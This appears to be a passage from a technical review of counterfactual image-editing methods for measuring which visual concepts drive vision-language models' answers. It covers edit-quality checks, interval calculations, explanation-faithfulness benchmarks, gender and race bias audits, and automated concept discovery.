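Because the weights add up to 1 in each picture, they show which region mattered most but not how much it mattered. A region can have a large weight even if blocking it hardly lowers the similarity. Blocking a distracting region can also raise the similarity, which gives that region a negative weight and can push another region's weight above 1. The unscaled drop in similarity, Δsₖ, is therefore more useful for estimating an effect.

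Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by gradually replacing the pixels it ranked highest with random noise, until about half the picture had changed. If the ranking is good, CLIP's accuracy should fall quickly, so the area under the accuracy curve should be small. On ImageNet the area was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the next best method. The test shows that the regions matter to CLIP. However, the method was designed to avoid this kind of noise, and the noise itself may have caused part of the fall.

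Agarwal and colleagues also used the method to check whether unusual backgrounds cause CLIP's errors, as is commonly assumed. The CounterAnimals benchmark divides photographs of animals into an easy and a hard set, and the lower accuracy on the hard set is attributed to such backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. After comparing the influential regions with outlines of the animals, Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set to the background. Far more errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

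Blocking the patches that show a glass also hides the tablecloth behind it, so it is still not the same as do(glass = absent). The model receives an incomplete picture, whereas the intended counterfactual is a complete picture of a table without a glass.

Cut-and-paste gives complete pictures, and Goyal and colleagues used it for their pictures of bathrooms and showers because it let them compute the true effect. But only one picture in each pair contains pasted edges, so a model could respond to those edges. Pasting a piece of tablecloth into the other picture would make the two more comparable.

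Generative editing usually looks more natural, but its errors are harder to see. For the COVAR dataset, Agarwal and colleagues started with 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object and used an image editor to place each object in 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. One CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the resulting 33,000 images than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but dropped by more than 50 points for others. Because the original photographs were unedited, the drop includes any damage the editor did to the objects. Regenerating each object's original background would separate this damage from the effect of the new setting.

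The background's influence also depended on the object's size. Across 18 CLIP-type models, Agarwal and colleagues attributed between 14% and 36% of errors to the background when they changed only the setting. When they also changed the object's scale, the range was 28% to 51%, and the share rose for every model. An image editor that makes a glass slightly smaller while changing the room could therefore make the room look more influential than it is.

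Fully synthetic scenes offer the most control. In a simple drawing, every pixel outside the glass can be identical in both versions. But a VLM may respond differently to drawings than to photographs, so an effect measured on drawings needs to be confirmed on photographs.

### Checking the edit

Ding and colleagues automate the check needed after each edit, that the concept changed and the rest of the image did not. Their software finds the object named in the instruction and outlines it with a small margin. It then aligns the original and edited images and marks every pixel whose colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably. An edit passes if it changed more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside.

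The second threshold is loose. In a picture of a million pixels, a wine glass might cover 20,000. Nearly 294,000 of the remaining pixels could change without the edit failing, an area almost 15 times as large as the glass. The check therefore detects large changes, such as a redrawn room, but misses small ones, such as a missing fork. A person or a recognition model also has to look at the result to determine whether the glass has become a tumbler or a different wine glass.

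Two people also judged 128 of the edits. The automatic check matched one person's judgment in 115 cases and the other's in 122, while the two people agreed in 111. By that standard the check does about as well as a person, but the two people's disagreement over 17 edits shows that whether an edit succeeded can be a matter of opinion.

When an edit failed, Ding and colleagues retried it once and excluded the photograph if it failed again. The retry fixed about 20% of the failures. Excluding the rest can change which kinds of scenes the estimate covers. For example, if an editor fails more often on crowded tables, the estimate describes the effect of a glass in photographs of emptier tables. Comparing the excluded photographs with the rest would reveal such a difference.

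### Querying the model and computing an interval

The researcher then puts the same question to the model about both versions, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other. Let pᵢ be the share of "yes" answers for photograph i with the glass and qᵢ the share without it. The estimate and its approximate 95% interval are

dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

d̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

d̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n

where n is the number of photographs and s the standard deviation of the differences dᵢ. The interval accounts for the variation between photographs and for the randomness of the answers, because both contribute to s.

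For a fixed number of queries, using more photographs usually improves the estimate more than repeating queries on the same photographs. Suppose again that the model's average probability of answering "yes" is about 0.60 with the glass and 0.50 without it, and that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.30 across photographs.

| Photographs | Answers per version | Total queries | 95% interval around 0.10 |
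|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | ± 0.052 |
| 200 | 50 | 20,000 | ± 0.044 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | ± 0.042 |

Doubling the number of photographs while keeping the total number of queries the same narrows the interval slightly more than querying the model five times as often. This calculation assumes the photographs are independent. In COVAR, where 20 images come from one original, treating each image as a separate photograph would make the interval too narrow. Averaging the results for the images from each original first avoids this.

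### Control edits

An interval shows how precise an estimate is, but a damaged tablecloth can produce a precise estimate of the wrong effect. Control edits measure how much the model's answer changes because of the editing itself. Suppose a researcher makes three edited versions of each photograph, with these invented results:

| Version | Average P(yes) | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a glass | 0.60 | – |
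| Re-rendered, no change requested | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Pepper mill removed | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Wine glass removed | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The simple comparison gives an effect of 0.13. But P(yes) falls by 0.03 when the software redraws the picture without removing the glass, perhaps because redrawing softens the lettering on the menu. Comparing this redrawn picture with the version without a glass, which has also passed through the editor, gives an effect of 0.10.

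Re-rendering doesn't require the software to fill a hole, so it can miss errors that occur only when an object disappears. Removing an irrelevant object of similar size, here the pepper mill, tests for those errors as well. Relative to this control, the effect of the glass is 0.09. A pepper mill may itself suggest a restaurant, so repeating the test with other objects, such as a telephone or a folded newspaper, helps show whether the result depends on the one chosen.

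Adding glasses to some photographs and removing them from others provides another check. Suppose any edit lowers P(yes) by 0.03 and a glass actually raises it by 0.10. Removing glasses then gives an estimate of 0.13, and adding them gives 0.07. The average is correct if the glass has the same effect in both groups of photographs and the editing error is the same size in both.

Controls matter even more when the outcome measure counts changes regardless of their direction. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.60 will, if asked twice about the same unedited photograph, give different answers 48% of the time. A researcher who counted changed answers would therefore find many after any edit, and only the excess over the control could be due to the glass. In an average of signed differences, changes from yes to no and from no to yes cancel out.

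A model can also be scored separately on how it reacts to relevant and irrelevant changes. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* for a model that recognises emotions from facial muscle movements. They switch off the model's internal variable for one movement at a time. The first score is the share of cases in which switching off a relevant movement shifts the prediction in the expected direction. The second is the share in which switching off an irrelevant movement leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. An oversensitive model could score well on the first and still score poorly on the second.

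### Carrying a change through to its consequences

An intervention on a concept can also change whatever depends on that concept. An edit that removes rain, for instance, should also make people's hair dry. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) automates such edits. A VLM lists the concepts in a picture and draws a graph of which ones influence which. The researcher or the VLM changes one concept, and the VLM works out new values for everything that depends on it. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then redraws the parts of the picture that show the changed concepts and is meant to preserve the rest. In one example, changing a person's gender also changes their facial hair.

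Komanduri and Wu tested this on 150 images, half celebrity portraits and half everyday scenes. They used a VLM to check whether each expected value was visible in the new picture. They measured the overall change with LPIPS, which scores how different two pictures look.

| Editing method | Expected values visible | Difference from original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 81% | 0.19 |
| DDIM inversion | 77% | 0.48 |
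| DDPM inversion | 71% | 0.21 |

The causal method was better on both measures, although almost a fifth of the expected values did not appear. The check also does not test whether the graph is correct. If the VLM's graph wrongly included an arrow from gender to hairstyle, an editor that changed hairstyle along with gender would score well. In the audit of the "doctor" classifier, an arrow from gender to clothing would mean that the researcher measured a total effect instead of the intended direct effect. A researcher should therefore inspect the list of carried-through changes before using the pictures.

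### Editing the concepts that a model cites

A VLM's explanation of its answer can provide the concept to edit. If a model answers that a picture shows rugby and cites the oval ball as the reason, one can make the ball round and ask again. Ding and colleagues call this Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). The tested model first answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer in the same conversation. A separate language model picks at most two visual concepts cited in the explanation and writes instructions for editing them. EDCT makes and checks the edits one after the other, and the tested model answers and explains again after each edit.

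A language model then gives the new answer 1 if it fits the edited scene and 0 if it doesn't, and gives the new explanation 1 if it relies only on things that are still true and 0 otherwise. The binary consistency score is the product of these two marks, averaged over edits. The language model also gives a graded score from 1 to 5, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the rugby example, the editor replaced the ball with a football, but the vision-language model again answered "rugby" and again cited the oval ball, so it scored 0.

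The benchmark has 300 picture-question pairs, of which 160 are about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about spatial relations. Ding and colleagues chose pairs they expected to be sensitive to edits, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Binary score | Graded score | Answer fits, one / two concepts | Explanation fits, one / two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
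| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 [0.41, 0.53] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 [0.38, 0.49] | 0.55 [0.51, 0.60] | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 [0.42, 0.53] | 0.53 [0.48, 0.57] | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 [0.45, 0.57] | 0.57 [0.52, 0.62] | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 [0.51, 0.62] | 0.59 [0.54, 0.64] | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
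| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 [0.55, 0.65] | 0.60 [0.56, 0.64] | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.56 |

Every model's explanations fitted the edited picture less often than its answers did. With two concepts instead of one, explanation scores fell for all six models, most of all for GLM-4.6V (from 0.62 to 0.48). Answer scores fell for four models and rose very slightly for the other two. The intervals for two concepts are wide, typically about ±0.08 to ±0.10, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. All six models did worst on spatial relations, where binary scores ranged from 0.22 for Gemma3-27B to 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

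A low score can mean that the model overlooked the edit, as Qwen2.5-VL did with the three-legged ostrich, or that it relied on other evidence and invented the reason it gave. The test doesn't distinguish between these causes. A model can also pass when its original explanation was wrong. Suppose it recognised rugby from the goalposts but cited the ball. After the edit it could answer "rugby" again, cite the goalposts and pass. Ding and colleagues accept unchanged answers because the remaining evidence may justify them, and they say that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the explanations name the true causes.

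The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of editor. Ding and colleagues retested Gemini 2.5 Flash with two editors and two language models. Each language model both extracted the concepts and judged the results.

| Extractor and judge | Editor | Binary score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Gemini Image | 0.61 [0.56, 0.67] | 0.65 [0.60, 0.70] |
| Qwen3-235B | FLUX.2 Max | 0.60 [0.55, 0.65] | 0.60 [0.56, 0.65] |
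| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Image | 0.53 [0.47, 0.59] | 0.57 [0.52, 0.62] |
| GPT-5.2 | FLUX.2 Max | 0.54 [0.49, 0.60] | 0.56 [0.52, 0.61] |

Replacing the language model shifted the binary score by 0.06 to 0.08, more than the 0.03 gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6V in the main results. Replacing the image editor shifted the binary score by only 0.01, but the graded score by up to 0.05. The same language model chose the concepts and made the judgements, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the difference.

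Five complete runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average binary score of 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The interval for the single run in the main table probably understates the uncertainty, because it implies a standard error of only about 0.025. Two people also scored 100 edits. They agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those 88.

The judge is given the editing instructions and scores answers as if the editor had carried them out. If an edit passes the pixel check but leaves the ball slightly oval, a model that correctly describes the ball as oval gets a 0. Ding and colleagues report no re-rendering control either, so some failures may come from damage elsewhere in the image.

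### Comparing stated causes with measured effects

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) develops a counterpart for text models that measures a concept's effect separately from the model's claims about it. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of trials. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender.

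For each concept in a question, Matton and colleagues use another language model to rewrite the text so that the concept changes or disappears. The causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the edit, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The "explanation-implied effect" is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across concepts, so it is high when a model's explanations mostly cite the concepts that most influence its answers.

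They collected 50 responses to each version of a question. Each question has few concepts, and its estimates are still noisy, so they used a statistical model to pool information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The scores below come from 30 questions per dataset, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
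| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but the results for individual concepts are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, much larger than that of any other concept, but none of the model's explanations gave wealth as a reason. The correlation can also be high when explanations omit an important concept. On the same question, it was 0.72 for GPT-3.5, which almost never cited wealth even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 on its answers.

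This question also shows why it matters whether an edit removes a concept or replaces it. With the original text, both GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined". When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. When they instead swapped which man was rich, both models were more likely to choose the man asking for help in the version where he was rich, and GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely. An experiment with only the swap would have missed how much mentioning wealth reduced how often the models chose either man.

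A similar measurement for a VLM would need a separate image edit for every concept, including those missing from the model's explanation. EDCT edits only the concepts in the explanation, so it can't detect whether an unmentioned concept, such as a person's gender, influenced the answer.

### Audits of perceived gender and race

In audits for social bias, researchers choose the concepts in advance and keep the rest of the scene as constant as they can. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate sets of pictures, each showing a similar person in the same role, such as a doctor, but with a different combination of race, gender or physical characteristics. After filtering, 171,000 image-caption pairs remained. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (Howard and Fraser, 2024) gave VLMs such pictures with identical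 prompts and found that the depicted attributes can significantly affect how toxic the text is and how often it contains words associated with competence. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) extended the approach to all 171,000 images and five open models, and also collected 78,000 responses per prompt from GPT-4o. One prompt asks for five keywords that describe the person's characteristics, without mentioning race or gender.

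Fully generated pictures may contain traces of the generator's own associations. If it draws female doctors in slightly different offices, a VLM may react to the office. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, therefore start from 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations. An image editor changes only the face, to produce ten versions of each photograph: women and men who look White, Black, Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern. The instructions keep the clothes, pose, expression, approximate age and background fixed, and allow small changes to hair or accessories only where the picture would otherwise look implausible. The intended race and gender were recognisable in 97.9% of the 480 images. (Whether one can change a social category by itself at all is a separate question.)

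Editing only the face can introduce its own errors. A feminine face on a masculine body may look odd, and a changed expression may make someone seem friendlier. Chen and colleagues checked whether such mismatches, changes of expression or the picture's framing could explain their results, and concluded that they could not. The pattern of differences in one of their tasks was also similar with other image editors.

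In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues showed five VLMs two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, which seemed better educated, or which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Ten versions of each photograph give 45 pairs, for a total of 2,160 pairs per question across all photographs. They showed each pair in both orders and kept a result only if the model chose the same person both times.

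The models favoured the male versions on income and the female versions on comfort. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to favour men on education, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed. The differences were largest on income. Black women often had win rates near zero against the other groups (50% would mean no preference), while the models often favoured white men. The clothes, room and pose were the same, so the faces are the most likely cause.

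The win rates may exaggerate weak preferences, because the rule about order discards pairs of answers in which the model chooses each person once. If a model independently chooses one person 60% of the time, it will choose that person twice in 36% of pairs and the other person twice in 16%, so the preferred person wins 69% of the pairs that remain. The distortion is probably small here, because Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of comparisons and most of those were refusals. It also can't explain rates near zero in a model with no preference, which would still average 50% after the discards.

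## Finding influential concepts without a fixed list

When researchers edit only concepts they chose in advance, they can't discover that a VLM depends on a concept nobody suspected. To find such concepts, they first propose candidates from easily obtained evidence, such as captions, correlations or the model's gradients. They then test each candidate by intervention, ideally on images that weren't used to propose it.

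### Why the test needs fresh images

A concept often has an unusually large effect in the photographs that led a researcher to consider it. Suppose, as before, that a glass raises P(yes) by 0.02 in restaurants and by 0.18 elsewhere. A researcher who notices glasses in photographs of homes and runs the test on those photographs will get 0.18, but the average effect across a collection with equal numbers of restaurant and other photographs is 0.10.

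Chance inflates estimates in a similar way. Suppose a researcher proposes 50 concepts, none of which has any effect, and tests each on 100 counterfactual pairs, so that each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. On average, the largest of the 50 estimates will be about 0.07. The concept with that estimate would look influential if the researcher reported it alone, but its estimate on new photographs would average zero.

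The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance also lets through too many false positives when there are many candidates. In 50 independent tests of concepts that have no effect, 2.5 will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests K, so each concept has to reach p < 0.05/K, which is 0.001 for 50 tests. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives to 5% at most, but it also misses more real effects. An estimate has to reach about 0.10 to pass, so a concept whose true effect is 0.10 will fail about half the time. Raising that concept's chance of passing to 90% takes about 190 pairs.

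An option that uses fewer resources is to pick the five most promising concepts from a first batch of photographs and test only those on a second batch. The significance threshold is then 0.01, and with 100 pairs a true effect of 0.10 passes about 78% of the time. The second batch also gives a fair estimate of each effect's size, as long as the researcher reports all five results. Estimates reported only if they pass a strict threshold are too high on average, even for real effects. For example, a concept with a true effect of 0.05 reaches the cut-off of 0.10 only when chance makes its estimate at least double the true effect.

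### Turning counterfactual images into hypotheses

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind for image classifiers. An image generator makes small changes to a picture until the classifier's decision flips. A second model describes the difference between the two pictures in words, and a language model looks for patterns across many of these descriptions. If a red metal ball turned brown in one pair, the classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects or brown ones. The language model uses descriptions of other pairs to narrow down the possibilities and proposes general rules.

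Zablocki and colleagues then test each proposed rule in two ways. First, they use a VLM to check which images contain the concept, and calculate how much the classifier's decision reveals about the concept's presence. Second, they use an image editor to add the concept to images that lack it and remove it from images that show it. They report CaCE and an estimated "probability of necessary and sufficient cause" (PNS), which is the share of images in which the edit changed the decision in the predicted direction. CaCE is PNS minus the share in which the decision changed in the opposite direction.

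The first test saves money because it needs no editing, but it can discard a real cause. Suppose a glass raises P(yes) by 0.10 and a restaurant setting raises it by 0.70. If restaurants make up 43% of the photographs with a glass and 57% of those without, the difference in settings lowers the average for photographs with a glass by about 0.10, which offsets the effect of the glass. The average answer would then be almost the same with and without a glass, so the glass would not reach the second test.

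Zablocki and colleagues first tried GIFT on 12 classifiers that they had trained to recognise a simple rule, such as "contains a cyan object", in computer-generated scenes. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. For the other, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but not the true rule, "red metal object". When the researchers combined the two proposals by hand, the combined rule scored higher than either one alone.

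If a classifier had learned its rule perfectly, a perfect edit would always flip its decision. The measured effects of the true rules were only 24% to 72%, so some edits must have failed or the classifiers must have made errors. Rules about material alone had the smallest effects (24% to 37%), perhaps because a scene often contains several metal or rubber objects and the editor left some in place. GIFT ranked the hypotheses well but probably underestimated their effects.

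On photographs of faces, a classifier that labelled people "old" or "young" gave these results:

| Concept | Uncertainty about the concept that the decision removes | PNS | CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 20.7% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
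| Drooping eyelids | 15.4% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Glasses and receding hairline together | 61.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% |

A receding hairline was more strongly associated with the decision than any other single concept, but editing it rarely changed the decision. Glasses had a much weaker association but the largest effect, probably because people with glasses in the training data were more often old. Changing both together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so a search that tests one concept at a time can miss an influential combination.

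The last classifier used images from a car's front camera to judge whether the car could turn right. Its makers had deliberately trained it to answer "no" when vehicles were in the left lane. GIFT found this bias, with a CaCE of 45% for "dense traffic in left lane". People who inspected images and decisions in an earlier study had missed it, and so did language models that proposed hypotheses without descriptions of counterfactual images. The broader concept "dense traffic" scored higher, at 51%, but an edit that adds dense traffic probably also puts vehicles in the left lane.

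### An agent that revises its hypothesis

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run the whole search. Their agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes code to generate and edit images and to record a vision model's scores for them. Once the agent has a hypothesis, a separate copy of the language model describes 20 images of the same kind of object, 10 with the suspected attribute and 10 without it, and an image generator creates them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent examines the exceptions to its hypothesis and begins another round.

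In one case, the agent first concluded that a model favoured teddy bears in educational settings. It changed this hypothesis after noticing that the highest-scoring pictures showed a child interacting with the bear. Most searches took two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten cost about $3.

Each round uses new images, but running more rounds still makes it more likely that a worthless hypothesis will pass by chance. If a worthless hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing in each round, at least one would pass within ten rounds about 40% of the time. A final test on another new set of images would catch most of these errors.

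The two groups of images also differ from counterfactual pairs, because the generator creates each image separately and may add its own associations. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always produced a man when prompted with "a person wearing a tie". They tested the agent on a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man, and varied how often the generator produced men. The agent always found this reliance, but needed more rounds when most images showed men.

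For a systematic evaluation, Li and colleagues built 130 object recognisers with 18 known types of reliance, including reliance on an object's colour, material, setting or state (such as an umbrella being open), and on the gender or age of the person with it. Each recogniser combines a detector for the object with a second model that checks for the attribute, and it lowers its score if the attribute is missing. The researchers reversed common associations in some recognisers. For example, a recogniser for aprons responded more strongly when a man wore the apron.

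The agent's descriptions predicted the recognisers' scores better after more rounds, and better than three methods that did not revise their conclusions. They were less accurate for the reversed associations. When a recogniser relied strongly on an attribute, a language model given the correct answer judged the agent's description closer to it than each rival's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. These percentages don't measure how often the agent found the right attribute.

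Ten further recognisers each relied on two attributes. The agent found both attributes for four of the five recognisers that required both, such as one for wooden benches on a beach, but for only one of the five that required either. For a recogniser that responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, the agent concluded that it responded to traditional park benches in natural settings. The agent could make the same kind of mistake with the restaurant photograph if either the tablecloths or the menu were enough for a "yes".

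Li and colleagues also applied the agent to CLIP and to YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes. The agent reported, for instance, that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The researchers then compared the average scores for real photographs with and without each attribute.

| Model and object | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
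|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences are all in the same direction in both kinds of image, which Li and colleagues take as strong support for the agent's findings. However, CLIP's differences are smaller on real photographs, and the one for wine glasses almost disappears. YOLOv8's differences are larger on real photographs, but this is weak evidence of a larger effect because those photographs are unedited, and the ones with crosswalks may also show pedestrians larger or in better light. The study did not test generative VLMs.

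### Ranking thousands of words

With access to a model's gradients, researchers can screen thousands of concepts in about a minute. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, start with as many as 20,000 common English words, plus medical terms. A CLIP-type model scores how well each word matches each of a few hundred images. The researchers run the same images through the generative VLM they want to explain, and fit a regression that predicts each word's scores from the VLM's activations. The regression weights give a concept vector vₖ for word k. The word's importance is

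ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

where aᵢ is the activation for image i, N the number of images, and S the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". The derivative is the same as in TCAV, but the score averages its size instead of counting how often it is positive.

Janizek and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for all the words, which for 20,000 words lowers the threshold to p < 0.0000025. The correction is weaker than it looks because they recompute each score on resampled versions of the same images, then run a t-test on the repeated scores. More repetitions make the t-statistic larger without adding new images. If a word's average score is half a standard deviation from zero, t is 2.5 after 25 repetitions and about 7 after 200, which is enough to pass the threshold. One could instead compare the average score with the spread of the resampled scores, which doesn't shrink with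 more repetitions.

The rankings also contain words that make little sense. In an experiment with photographs of fish and golf balls, the top 25 words for "fish" included "carp" and "freshwater", but also "syndicate" and "syrian". A high rank is therefore a reason to look at the images that best match a word, but the word may not describe what they share well.

To check the scores against known effects, Janizek and colleagues trained models on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red or green objects. Across 800 comparisons, the correlation between the scores and the true effects was 0.53. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but the method failed for left/right and top/bottom. For two of the six, the expected words were not significant, so the researchers replaced them with words from the top of the results, such as "loops" and "spots" for empty and filled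 shapes. Those two successes are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the words after seeing the results.

The ranking did have a clear advantage over correlation in a second test. The test used a feature that counted against a label in training but was associated with that label in the images used for the analysis. The ranking gave the feature's effect the correct sign in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for correlations with the model's output.

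Janizek and colleagues then applied the ranking to photographs of skin lesions. With example cases in the prompt, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct classified lesions more accurately on darker skin but less accurately on lighter skin. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) ranked among the top concepts for "malignant", except on lighter skin with examples in the prompt. The photographs that best matched these words actually showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions before a biopsy. If the ranking is right, ink should raise the probability of "malignant" in every condition except lighter skin with examples.

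To test this, the researchers generated new pictures of plain skin and drew four purple dots on each. As predicted, the dots affected the model's output for darker skin with and without examples, but for lighter skin only without them. Because the pictures were new, the result can't be an artefact of the images that suggested the hypothesis. They drew only purple dots, so the effect could come from dark marks in general rather than purple ink specifically.

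In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "collar", "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". Generated pictures of skin on a face or scalp also received lower probabilities than pictures of plain skin. These pictures contained no lesions, although Janizek and colleagues describe the result as a difference between "identical lesions" on different backgrounds. The experiment shows that the background affects the model's answer for healthy skin, but not whether it would make the model miss a real cancer. For chest X-rays, "wiring" ranked among the top concepts for "abnormal", and the best-matching images showed pacemakers and monitoring leads. The study reports no edit that tests whether wiring affects the model's answer, so this remains a hypothesis.

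### What makes a VLM prefer one image to another

*Visual Persuasion* searches for concepts that affect the choices of nine VLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In four tasks, each VLM chose between two products to buy, two houses to recommend, two job candidates to hire or two hotels to book. The researchers started with 100 images per task. They began by passing each one through the image editor once, so even the "original" versions had gone through it.

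The simple edits came from a single instruction, such as to make the hotel more appealing without changing its structure. The researchers then tried three ways of improving the instruction over 10 to 30 rounds. In the competitive method, which did best overall, Gemini 3 Flash judges two edited versions of an image under three different prompts and explains what the loser lacks. A language model uses these comments to write several new instructions, and the best resulting image competes with the winner in the next round. The contest ends when the votes are nearly even.

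For the final evaluation, each VLM compared every pair of versions in both orders, and the researchers excluded choices that changed with the order. For the competitive method, the table gives the average probability that a version won its comparisons. People made the same kind of choice in a separate experiment.

| Who chose | Original | Simple edit | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.224 | 0.571 | 0.734 |
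| GPT-4o | 0.246 | 0.565 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.265 | 0.532 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.273 | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.284 | 0.561 | 0.699 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.290 | 0.544 | 0.702 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.564 | 0.679 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.536 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.326 | 0.568 | 0.673 |
| People | 0.289 | 0.588 | 0.663 |

Across tasks and methods, simple edits raised the probability by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and optimisation often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Each version's average also depends on how it did against the third version, so these differences are not win rates against the original. Selection could have inflated the result for Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the images during optimisation. But the shift was larger for Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o, which had no part in the optimisation. The study has no results for models released after these nine, so it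 can't show whether newer models react the same way.

The edits were meant to change an item's appearance but not the item itself. To check this, the researchers asked people to match 400 originals with their optimised versions. Two people judged each pair, and both got it wrong in only 11 cases, 10 of which were job candidates. However, an item can be improved and still be recognisable. The edits added pools and patios to houses and better furniture to hotels, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these changes could rationally make an option more attractive.

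The study involved 154 people in three experiments. In the first, 64 people made 1,920 choices, and their preferences shifted about as much as the VLMs' did, so a large shift does not indicate a weakness specific to machines. In the second, 50 people compared the optimised images from the three methods with each other, and each method won about half the time. The VLMs, by contrast, chose images from the competitive method in 54% to 77% of such comparisons, and images from a method that relied on a critic's comments instead of a contest in only 13% to 31%.

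In the third experiment, 40 people chose between images after an editor had tried to remove the differences between them. Three rounds of editing weakened both people's and VLMs' preference for the optimised image but did not eliminate it.

A VLM described how each optimised version differed from its original. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised the groups into themes to identify what the edits had in common.

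| Task | Main themes |
|---|---|
| Hotels | Plants, luxury furniture, warm light, murals and wood panelling, richer colours, well-dressed guests and staff |
| Houses | Twilight, landscaping, patios and pools, improved exteriors, no power lines or vehicles |
| Job candidates | Business clothes, office backgrounds, closer framing, smiles, desks and tablets |
| Products | Furnished or outdoor settings, props, golden light, people using the product, open products showing their contents |

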